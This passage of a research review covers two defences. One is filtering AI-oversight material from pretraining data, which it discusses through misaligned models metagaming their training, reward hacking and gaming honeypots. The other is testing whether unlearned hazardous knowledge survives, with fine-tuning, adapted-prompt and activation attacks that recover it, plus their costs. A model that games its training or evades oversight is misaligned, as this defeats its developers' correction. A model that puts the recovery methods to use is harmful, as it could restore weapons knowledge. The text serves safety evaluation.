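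This is encouraging because the two subjects overlap so much. The bluntest version of Millidge's proposal would have discarded all machine-learning papers, but the experiment suggests that a developer can be more selective. How much safer the filtered models would be depends on whether they can work out the missing information or look it up.

Other researchers have considered filtering text about AI to change how a model tends to behave, rather than to limit what it knows. They worry that a model trained on many stories about treacherous AI systems may learn to act like one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes experiments on models with 6.9 billion weights whose pretraining data differed only in what it contained about AI systems. Ordinary text about AI made the models more misaligned when a prompt described them as AI assistants. Adding text about well-behaved AI systems made them less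 misaligned, and the improvement lasted through later training.

The team also tried removing almost all discussion of AI. O'Brien, who worked on the project, says this brought a modest improvement in a simple test, but that adding positive text worked far better. The team therefore did not make filtering a central recommendation, and has since said it does not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI.

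That result bears on how to give a model good intentions, but it gives little guidance on what a model should know if its intentions turn out to be bad. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* also distinguishes filtering that shifts a model's character from filtering that limits its ability to scheme, for instance by removing text about honeypots (situations that testers set up to tempt a model into misbehaving). The paper's experiments removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, and it presents the extension of its results to misalignment as a hypothesis.

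The most specific proposal comes from Cam Tice's *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them* (2026). Tice, who works at Geodesic and took part in the subversion experiment, thinks it plausible that companies should keep the details of their training environments, tests and oversight methods out of the pretraining data of any model that might be dangerous. He is concerned about metagaming, in which a model reasons about the process that trains or tests it and not only about the task. He cites a report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, spontaneously considered how its actions could affect its future behaviour through training, and evidence that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a particular training algorithm reinforces different behaviours.

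A model with such knowledge might choose its answers during training to protect habits that its developers want to change. Tice argues that filtering is technically feasible, could make metagaming less useful, and may preserve people's ability to catch alignment failures in the short term. He is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful, but says he relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and he wants more experiments before anyone makes formal recommendations.

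New material of this kind keeps appearing. O'Brien points out that, without filtering, future models will learn from detailed accounts of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says it is unclear how much this would help a misaligned model. The writers of such accounts want other developers to learn from them, so filtering the accounts out of training data may be better than keeping them secret.

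### The case against making models ignorant of AI risk

A model that has never read about AI risk would give poor advice about it. *Alignment Pretraining* predicts that filtering out discussion of misalignment would make models' understanding of AI much worse. This could hinder attempts to automate alignment research and leave policymakers and the public less informed about the risks of building superintelligent AI.

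Millidge anticipated the problem for research and suggested first pretraining a model without the alignment material and testing it for safety with whatever tools are available. If it passed, the developer could fine-tune it on alignment research under close monitoring. He would still withhold the exact tests from this research model, since they would be used to check it too. Roger's exemptions similarly limit the sensitive knowledge to models whose work requires it.

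These arrangements help researchers more than the public, who would still be talking to the filtered model. Tice's narrower target serves the public better, because a citizen asking whether advanced AI could be dangerous needs the general arguments but not the details of one company's test environments. But the narrower filter also leaves a model more to reason from, so it gives up some of the protection that Millidge wanted.

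Removing knowledge could also make training go wrong. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the training program grades it. Some alignment researchers expect that a model that has never read about reward hacking would do it less often. But if the model discovered reward hacking anyway and was rewarded for it, it would lack the context to recognise the behaviour as a fault. They think it would then be more likely to become misaligned and less likely to correct itself. This objection is much stronger against removing the concept of reward hacking than against removing the details of a particular grading program.

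Other sceptics think filtering would make little difference, because a system capable of taking over the world could come up with the same ideas itself. Millidge replied that nobody yet knows whether this is true, and that filtering has little downside because the forums he had in mind make up a tiny fraction of a training set of trillions of tokens. He was less sure about removing machine-learning papers, since that might weaken a model's general abilities, but he was willing to accept that risk. The sceptics' argument is strong for a vastly superhuman system but much weaker for a model that needs pages of visible reasoning to reconstruct an idea.

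*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* raises a political objection as well: filtering lets developers suppress whatever information they consider unwanted. It cites a 2024 *Financial Times* article on how Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile keywords they associate with offences such as inciting subversion of the state. An AI company that filters text about its own oversight could also remove criticism of that oversight, intentionally or not. The company could reduce this worry by publishing the categories of text it removes and letting outsiders inspect the filter.

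### No equivalent of WMDP for the misaligned model

Developers use WMDP to measure weapons knowledge, but there appears to be no public benchmark that they use in the same way for knowledge of training and oversight. *Alignment Pretraining* introduced a new evaluation, but it measures whether a model behaves in an aligned way, not what it knows. The subversion experiment did measure knowledge, but its measure is not yet a common standard for comparing models from different companies.

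A public benchmark would also be awkward to build. Questions about how companies catch misaligned models would end up on the web, where later models could learn from them. WMDP has a similar problem, which its designers handled by asking about neighbouring knowledge and keeping the most sensitive questions private. Unlike virology, though, training environments and monitoring differ between companies and change often, so a question about last year's monitoring system may reveal little about whether a model understands the current one.

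For now, an assessor probably has to write private questions about the company's own tests and safeguards. The assessor should also ask a comparable model trained on unfiltered data the same questions, because a wrong answer from the filtered model proves little if the unfiltered model gets it wrong too. Finally, the assessor should ask both models general questions about machine learning to check whether the filter removed more than the developer intended.

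## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is still in the weights

An unlearned model that fails a quiz may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. The difference matters for both adversaries because a person with the weights can often recover suppressed knowledge, and a misaligned model still has it wherever it runs. Deeb and Roger distinguish the two cases by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and checking whether others come back.

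### How the split test works

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and a developer trained and then unlearned the same model in that world. If unlearning removes the date, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world the model came from. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another.

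Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack:

1. Collect facts that the original model knows and the developer wants gone. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing all but one of them doesn't help anyone guess the last.
2. Unlearn all of them, or take a model whose developer has already done so.
3. Split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a held-back part, V.
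4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T, trying several learning rates.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.
6. Give the original model the same fine-tuning and measure its accuracy on V as a baseline.

"Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975" and "Pac-Man came out in 1980" are independent in this sense, because learning the first doesn't help anyone work out the second. If training a model on the first fact brings back the second, the second must have been in the weights already. This tends to happen because the developer suppressed both facts in the same way, so undoing the suppression for one often undoes it for the other.

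Researchers had measured how quickly a model relearns removed material. Deeb and Roger object that this measure has no reliable baseline. If the knowledge returns after a hundred training steps, a tester can't say whether that is fast enough to prove the knowledge was still there. Some defences also slow down fine-tuning on purpose, which makes suppressed knowledge look more fully removed than it is. With independent facts, the tester can train for much longer without worrying that the training is supplying the answers.

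### Recovery of 88% or more

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion weights. They used four sets of facts. The first, Years, contains twentieth-century events and their dates. The second contains questions from the MMLU exam, whose subjects they sorted into ten categories with little in common. The third contains 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after they discarded any that tested a skill or resembled another question. The fourth, Random Birthdays, pairs randomly generated names with random years of birth. The model couldn't have learned these pairs in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger first fine-tuned it to learn them.

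They compared three unlearning methods. RMU scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the target facts with ordinary training on text worth keeping. The third method trains the model on wrong answers. They tuned each method so that accuracy on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned from plain sentences but retrained and tested with four-option questions, so a method couldn't pass by hurting the model's performance on only one format. Each run used 628 questions for T and 157 for V.

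RMU and gradient difference both brought accuracy down well, and training on wrong answers did so less. Retraining then reversed most of the loss. Deeb and Roger report the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining)

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

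If the original model scores 70% on the held-back questions and the unlearned model gets back to 61.6%, the recovery rate is 61.6 ÷ 70, or 88%. But a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. Counting only accuracy above 25%, the unlearned model's recovery rate is 36.6 ÷ 45, or 81%. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error of an accuracy figure at up to 5.5 points either way. Applied to the 61.6%, that would put the above-chance rate between about 69% and 94%. Most of the knowledge is back by any of these calculations, but an assessor comparing two methods with similar rates should allow for errors of this size.

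In one experiment on Years, Deeb and Roger made RMU more aggressive until the model's accuracy on the knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered the dates. They also attacked the unlearned Zephyr model that RMU's designers had published and recovered most of its lost WMDP accuracy.

RepNoise, a defence designed to withstand fine-tuning, did no better. After a wider search over training settings, the protected model scored as well on the held-back facts as the original did after fine-tuning.

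### Facts that a tester plants first

The results were different for Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, which is slightly better than guessing, probably because Deeb and Roger report the best score from many training settings. These two methods therefore seem to have removed most of what the model had learned about the birthdays. The recovery rate after RMU was still high, so RMU had not.

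An early version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining brought the birthdays back after unlearning. That version's dataset mistakenly listed some names more than once, with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the result changed for gradient difference and wrong answers. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, whereas pretraining stores facts more deeply. They tested only one set of planted facts, so the explanation is tentative.

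The finding matters because planting facts is a convenient way to build an unlearning benchmark. TOFU, for example, consists of questions about fictitious authors, so a researcher can be sure that a model learned about them only from the fine-tuning. But success at removing these facts may be weak evidence that a method can remove virology that a model absorbed from thousands of papers. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend testing on pretrained knowledge.

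Deeb and Roger have some evidence that the test did not miss birthdays that were still in the weights. In a separate experiment, it recovered birthdays that they knew were still there. They taught a model random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first half. They also made the model keep other birthdays of the same kind, which forced it to suppress particular people's dates instead of the whole topic. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

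Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss knowledge if an unlearning method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, because exposing one fact would then not expose the others. A high recovery rate therefore proves that the knowledge is present, but a low rate is only evidence that it is gone.

The test also needs facts that don't help to explain one another, so it doesn't work for skills. Nobody can divide the ability to write code, for example, into two halves with nothing in common. A misaligned model might use specific details of a company's monitoring, which would probably suit the test well, or a general understanding of deception, which would not.

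### Eliciting and teaching

Eliciting fine-tuning brings out knowledge that is already in the weights, while teaching fine-tuning supplies it from outside.

Testers can easily confuse remembering with relearning, and Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. Lynch and colleagues had taken a model that was supposed to have forgotten Harry Potter and retrained it on the first three books. Those books answer some of the test questions, such as who Harry's friends are, so the model might have remembered the answers or simply learned them again.

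A human misuser with the weights is a threat whether they recover knowledge left in the model or teach it the material again. If a few hours of training on published papers make a model useful for building a weapon, the danger is the same either way. A teaching test measures how much data and effort that training takes. Because the training itself can supply the knowledge, the test can't show what the model knew beforehand.

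An eliciting test is also evidence about a misaligned model that can never fine-tune itself, because any facts the split test recovers about a company's monitoring are in the model and might come out in some other way. If the assessor has to supply the facts before the model can state them, the result is no reason to think the model had them.

Text on the same subject that doesn't state the answers falls between the two, because it might still help a model narrow down its guesses. The best check is to give the same training to a comparable model that never had the knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with the birthdays. If that model improves just as much, some of the improvement comes from the text. Developers seldom have such a model for pretrained knowledge, so they have to rely mostly on choosing independent facts.

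### Harmless text and adapted prompts

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that they could recover unlearned knowledge without using any of the removed facts. They attacked three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the published RMU model. For the second, they used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method related to gradient ascent. They trained the third to refuse questions about the same dangerous subjects, to see whether unlearning was any better than ordinary refusal training.

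The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The table gives each version's accuracy on the same questions.

| Condition | RMU (%) | NPO (%) | Refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on ten harmless passages | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Adapted text placed before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Editing the activations while the model runs | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

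The ten passages came from text that the developers wanted the model to keep, and they did not overlap with the dangerous material. They restored 93% of RMU's original above-chance accuracy and 70% of NPO's. A thousand passages restored all of that accuracy for every version. Ten passages can't teach a model much about dangerous pathogens, so nearly all of this knowledge must still have been in the weights.

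The other two attacks leave the weights unchanged, so they are even clearer evidence that the knowledge is still there. In one, Łucki and colleagues searched for text that would stop the model from treating a question as hazardous. Earlier attempts with a standard version of this attack had failed against RMU, partly because RMU's scrambled activations also disrupt the search. After Łucki and colleagues adapted the attack to RMU, a single piece of text tuned on only six questions raised accuracy across the whole benchmark from 29.9% to 53.9%, though they needed access to the weights to find it.

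Some tests of a model's internals can also miss knowledge. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers from the intermediate layers of a model unlearned with RMU, but even the best layer gave only 31.8% accuracy, barely better than the model's normal output. A tester relying on that result alone might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Such tests depend on the activations, which RMU scrambles, so they can fail even when the weights still contain the answer.

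NPO resisted every attack in the table better than RMU did, and Łucki and colleagues think it shows signs of deeper unlearning. But it also did more damage to the model's general knowledge, with an MMLU score of 52.1%, five points below RMU's.

Hu and colleagues went further and tested whether harmless text could restore full answers. They used gradient ascent and related methods to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. They then retrained the models on general paragraphs based on public articles, after checking that the paragraphs didn't directly answer any test question. For 70 questions, they removed the four options and had the model write its own answer, which another language model graded from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after gradient ascent and rose to 6.2 after retraining, close to the quality of the original model's answers. The grader scored relevance, so confident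 but wrong answers may have scored too high.

In a version of the Harry Potter experiment, they also got the model to produce a name again by retraining it on passages without any sentences containing "Hermione" or "Granger". This worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, but became harder as the unlearning went deeper. They saw the same pattern with TOFU's invented authors, so planted facts can also come back if a developer stops unlearning too early.

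A smaller experiment helps to explain why this works. Hu and colleagues taught a model lists of first names in which "Mark" came straight after "Anthony", and then made it unlearn them. They retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced "Mark" again every time, although the retraining text never included that name. With three repetitions it did so 23% of the time, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made each name less likely, but the link between them had survived.

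The choice of harmless text mattered too. In the same setting, lists of women's names restored the pair 20% of the time and gibberish 9%. A tester who retrains on only one kind of harmless text and sees little change may have picked text too remote from the subject.

### Whether weight attacks predict prompt attacks

A company that hosts a model mostly worries about people who can only send it text. The company can't try every prompt, so its tests may miss one that draws out the unlearned knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether attacks on the model's weights and activations can reveal this risk in advance, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

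"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" tested 65 models. Sixty-four came from applying eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saving eight versions of each at different stages, and the other was a published model. The paper tested 11 attacks on every model, five through prompts and six through the weights or activations. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much biology knowledge as the best prompt attack.

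They repeated the comparison with a prompt attack that AISI had kept private. The AISI staff on the project knew how it worked, but the researchers who ran the rest of the study didn't. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models. A fine-tuning test therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what an unseen prompt could extract, but the five exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

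The estimate can also be far too cautious. Representation rerouting, a relative of RMU, had the study's best balance between lower WMDP scores and preserved general ability. Its biology accuracy was 26%. The best of the five prompt attacks raised this to only 28%, while fine-tuning raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. Better prompts might still recover more, because a low figure from prompts may reflect how hard the testers tried. Che and colleagues' best prompt attack on RMU reached 34%, but Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's accuracy to 53.9% on a different model with adapted text.

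For a hosted model, an assessor can treat the prompt result as a lower estimate of how much a determined user could extract, and the fine-tuning result as a rough upper estimate. When the two are far apart, the assessor doesn't yet know the actual amount. Che and colleagues also found that milder attacks on the weights, such as fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, tended to succeed on the same models as prompt attacks. Adding information from weight attacks to their forecasts of the worst prompt attack raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All their models were versions of Llama 3 8B, so the relationship may be different for other models.

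Fine-tuning also took little data or compute. No attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. Some of these attacks trained on biology papers from the removed material, so a little of the gain may have come from new learning, though a run this short can't teach much of a subject.

TAR was the only method that held up. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score on the unlearned knowledge by more than ten points. However, it scored 1.2 out of 10 for conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues consider its resistance unremarkable, because a model that can barely write fluent text has few capabilities left to protect.

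### Newer methods

These results have led researchers to try methods that would change what the weights contain, with real but uneven progress. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses all the target facts, so fine-tuning on any of them disables the whole mechanism. Its method tries to build several mechanisms instead. The developer divides the target facts into groups A, B and C, then trains the model in three stages. The first suppresses A while keeping B and C, the second suppresses A and B while keeping C, and the third suppresses all three.

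Qian and colleagues tested the method with Deeb and Roger's procedure, on Zephyr-7B and WMDP. When they retrained on C and tested on A, ordinary RMU scored 43% and the layered version 26%, which is about what guessing would give. When they swapped A and C, the layered version protected slightly less well than ordinary RMU (50% against 45%). The protection therefore depends on which facts the attacker has. Combining the method with SimNPO, a variant of NPO, made the protection weaker but more even between the two directions.

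When they also replaced the retraining questions with raw documents, the layered model's score on A rose from 26% to 36%. Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that documents are a stronger attack on methods like RMU, because documents may restore the model's internal processing more directly. Documents on a subject also contain more information than a set of questions, so part of the rise could come from the model learning the material from them rather than recovering what it already knew.

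A good score for layered unlearning is hard to interpret. Deeb and Roger warned that their test would miss facts hidden in separate places, and layered unlearning deliberately suppresses different groups of facts by different mechanisms. The 26% on group A may mean that the layers hide those facts well from someone who has only group C. An assessor testing such a method should try every combination of groups and report the highest score.

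Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's outputs, has produced stronger evidence of removal. Companies already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by using it to show how little a model's outputs reveal about its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two models' outputs were almost identical, even on Korean text.

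The bilingual model had now unlearned Korean perfectly by any test of its answers. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. They also trained a network with random starting weights to imitate the English-only model, and it then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The English-only model's outputs contained almost no Korean, so the new network had none to learn from them. The bilingual model relearned Korean faster because imitation had left its old weights largely in place.

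A developer can use this by applying an ordinary unlearning method to a model and then distilling the result into a fresh network. In Lee and colleagues' small-scale experiments, which removed either Korean or multiplication and division, the distilled models were much slower to relearn the material. Some were nearly as slow as models that had never been trained on it. Results were worse when the initial unlearning had been poor. On arithmetic, RMU left the original model with more of the unwanted skill and less of the wanted one than a rival method did, and the models distilled from it were easier to retrain.

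Training a fresh network costs a great deal, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights and repairing the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·N

where N is random noise, β sets its size, and α runs from 0, which leaves the weights as they were, to 1, which discards them entirely. A larger α makes relearning slower and the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels on only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

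The advantage was smaller on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues tested a mild version of the method (α = 0.25) on Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-weight model from Google, with the WMDP material as the knowledge to unlearn. The model relearned the material more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they didn't distil for long enough, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

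Lee and colleagues retrained on the removed material itself, which is teaching fine-tuning, so their results aren't directly comparable with Deeb and Roger's 88%. But their Korean and arithmetic experiments included the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from earlier relearning tests, a model that never had the knowledge. If a distilled model relearns no faster than that baseline, its weights probably give it no head start. They had no such baseline for Gemma, so a developer who claims to have removed virology by distillation should run the split test too.

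*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning in AI agents, observes that researchers who change a model's weights to make it unlearn generally treat its answers to held-out questions as sufficient evidence of what it still knows. It adds that methods that leave the weights alone and instead filter or edit what passes through the model may suppress the output without changing the underlying representation.

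### Knowledge that the model may not be able to reach

A high recovery rate shows that the knowledge is in the weights, but the model may still be unable to use it. Łucki and colleagues found that their adapted text often got an RMU model to choose the right options. In conversation, the model would discuss the dangerous subjects again, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. Hu and colleagues could easily get an RMU model to answer multiple-choice questions again, but couldn't get it to complete sentences on the same material.

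A misaligned model would need to recall facts unprompted and combine them into a plan. An assessor who finds a high recovery rate should therefore repeat the measurement with open-ended questions before concluding that the model could use the knowledge.

The attacks also used methods unavailable to a model working only in its context. Łucki and colleagues used full access to the weights to search for their text, and all the fine-tuning attacks changed the weights. A model that can only write text might find wording that has the same effect, since such wording exists, but these experiments don't show that it could.

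The developer might also restore the knowledge by accident. Fine-tuning on ten harmless passages undid most of RMU's effect on Zephyr, and companies often fine-tune a model again after its first release. A routine update that included some ordinary biology could restore the suppressed virology knowledge, and a misaligned model would then have it without having done anything to recover it. If a model's recovery rate was high, an assessor should repeat the tests after every update.

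## Measuring how much training a person needs to put the knowledge back

Even if a model has lost all its knowledge of virology, someone who has its weights can teach it the subject again. Tamper resistance is how much effort that takes. To measure it, an assessor fine-tunes the model on text about the removed subject, as an attacker would, and tests it at intervals until it does as well as a comparable model that never lost the knowledge.

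### What to report

Researchers usually give the length of an attack in steps, where one step is one adjustment of the weights. The amount of data per step can differ greatly between studies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models using 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens per step, or at most 32,768 tokens. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used 262,144 tokens per step, at least eight times as many. At those sizes, 5,000 steps in the protein study cover at least four times as much data as 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

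The number of tokens is easier to compare, and it also gives the amount of computation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The number of arithmetic operations in training, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, prediction takes about two operations per weight, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Dividing C by a processor's speed gives the hours of work, and multiplying the hours by the processor's hourly rental price gives the cost.

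The computing cost doesn't include the work of finding suitable text, which may take an expert for some subjects. Evaluators should therefore report how many documents the attack used, where they came from and whether a real misuser could get them. They should also report what counted as success and how the attack affected the model's other abilities, because a model that relearns virology but can no longer write clearly is of little use.

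A failed attack doesn't prove that other attacks would fail. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs give a lower bound on what the worst attack could achieve, so the amount of training an assessor measures is at best an upper limit on what a skilled attacker would need. The assessor should try several attacks, tune the settings of each, and report the one that works with the least training.

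The result of fine-tuning depends partly on the random order of the training examples, so an attack may fail once and succeed on the next try. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average to succeed. An attack that costs $50 per run and works one time in five therefore costs $250 on average to succeed. An attacker who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

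### Training against simulated attacks

Most defences against fine-tuning start from a finished model. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the best known of those that practise against the attack itself. Its developer first scrambles the model's hazardous knowledge, much as RMU does, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text, as an attacker would.
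2. Measure how well the attacked copy handles hazardous text.
3. Adjust the original model's weights in a direction that should make the same attack less successful.
4. Train the original on ordinary text as well, so that it keeps its other abilities.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · average over A of L_resist(A(θ)) + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

where A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack A. L_resist is low when the attacked model still does badly on hazardous text, and L_keep is low when the original model does well on ordinary text. The two λs set the balance between these aims.

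Every training cycle contains a whole simulated attack, so these attacks have to be much shorter than those a real attacker could run. The developer is relying on the model to withstand longer and different attacks than those used in training, but the method has failed against such attacks.

Qi and colleagues found that small changes to existing fine-tuning attacks were often enough to make a failed attack on TAR or RepNoise succeed. They changed details such as the random order of the examples, the fine-tuning software and the learning-rate settings. They also found that the format of the test prompts could alter how safe a model appeared, so a defence may look durable partly because of how its designers asked the questions.

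TAR also damages the model, as its low conversation score in Che and colleagues' tests showed. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparisons for these reasons and because they considered it computationally demanding and delicate. They instead used circuit breaking, which Che and colleagues had tested under the name representation rerouting. It trains small sets of added weights so that the model's activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. In some models, O'Brien and colleagues combined it with latent adversarial training, which resembles TAR but disturbs the model's activations during training instead of fine-tuning a copy.

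Later work has made the testing more systematic. TamperBench, a benchmark from February 2026, runs nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and tunes each attack's settings to each model. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful requests worded as jailbreaks. Because this kind of attack mainly removes a model's refusals, an assessor has to measure separately how quickly the model relearns a subject such as virology.

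In *One Step to the Side* (May 2026), Zloczower and colleagues concluded, as Qi and colleagues had, that defences against malicious fine-tuning fail when the attacker adapts to them. For defences added after training, an assessor should probably assume that a few hundred fine-tuning steps will restore the knowledge unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by never teaching the model the knowledge. They filtered the pretraining data in two stages. For the first, they had a large language model pick out technical terms from scientific papers on the target subject, and used these as a blocklist. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data without further checks. About 92% of the documents passed this way, with almost no computation.

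In the second stage, a small classifier scored how likely each remaining document was to contain the target knowledge. Its training examples came mostly from scientific papers, so it might have missed the same facts in a lecture or an exam. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lecture transcripts, articles and exam questions, and added those to the training examples.

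The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every document that contains two blocklist terms. It removed 8.4% of the main training data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. The weak version is identical in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 5.0% of the data. Even the most elaborate filter tested added less than 1% to the computation for training.

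O'Brien and colleagues then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. Before comparing the models, they had to address a flaw in WMDP. Always picking the longest answer to its biology questions scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They kept only the 868 questions that three other models couldn't guess from the answers alone. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the options. Guessing gives about 25% on both tests.

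| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Answers scored separately (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

On the second test, the model trained with the strong filter scored no better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept more than half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That remaining advantage may come partly from real knowledge in documents the filter missed and partly from skill at eliminating implausible answers.

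For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers from the WMDP project, including those its designers had used to write the questions. The attack made two passes through the papers, totalling 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. They ran it four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added weights. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack substantially better than models with circuit breaking, and that filtering withstood more than ten times as much training as earlier defences.

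Their graphs give only the average of the four runs, though, a practice that Qi and colleagues criticised in TAR's evaluation.

The same amount of ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the target subject, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had little suppressed knowledge to bring back.

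An attack that altered the model's activations was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice test, but not when the researchers scored each answer separately. They suspect the attack taught the model general tricks for multiple choice. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the target subject to the training data, hoping that an attacker would have to correct the model's mistakes before teaching it the facts. The false documents seemed to slow the attack slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with biological language, which helped them guess. They also think that false facts made up separately for each document may not have given the models a coherent false belief.

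### What the attack costs

The formula gives the price of the attack. With 6.9 billion weights and 300 million tokens,

C ≈ 6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An H100, a widely used Nvidia processor, can manage about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on this kind of work, so a single one would finish the attack in under nine hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $35. Maiwald and colleagues estimate about $50, based on the processor time that the original researchers reported. The developer used about 2,500 times as much computation as the attack to train each model, and about 20 times as much to build and run even the most elaborate filter.

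Maiwald and colleagues describe 10,000 steps of training as the most an attacker needs to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present the same training as an attack that their models withstood. If the models had not fully recovered by then, full recovery would cost more, but ten times as much training would still cost only about $500.

O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker to have more trouble getting data than computing power. They point out that anyone who can run 100 training steps already has the hardware, code and expertise to run several thousand. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and from this they estimate that an attacker's data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts.

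That estimate could be too high or too low. Much of the work on WMDP went into exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical literature. Someone who knew which papers to look for could probably collect a similar set for much less. But WMDP deliberately avoids the most dangerous details. Text that contains them may be rare or secret, and an attacker might need expertise to recognise or write it. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort of building such a dataset relates to what fine-tuning on it achieves.

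An assessor can test this directly by giving a person with the assumed skills a fixed budget and a few weeks to build a dataset, then fine-tuning the model on whatever they collect. This would be more realistic than fine-tuning on the papers the exam was based on.

The filtered model learned the removed subject slowly under one kind of attack, and its general knowledge of biology was still a basis for learning more. Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead researchers, therefore went too far when he said in a University of Oxford announcement, as the study came out, that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

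### Filtering single tokens

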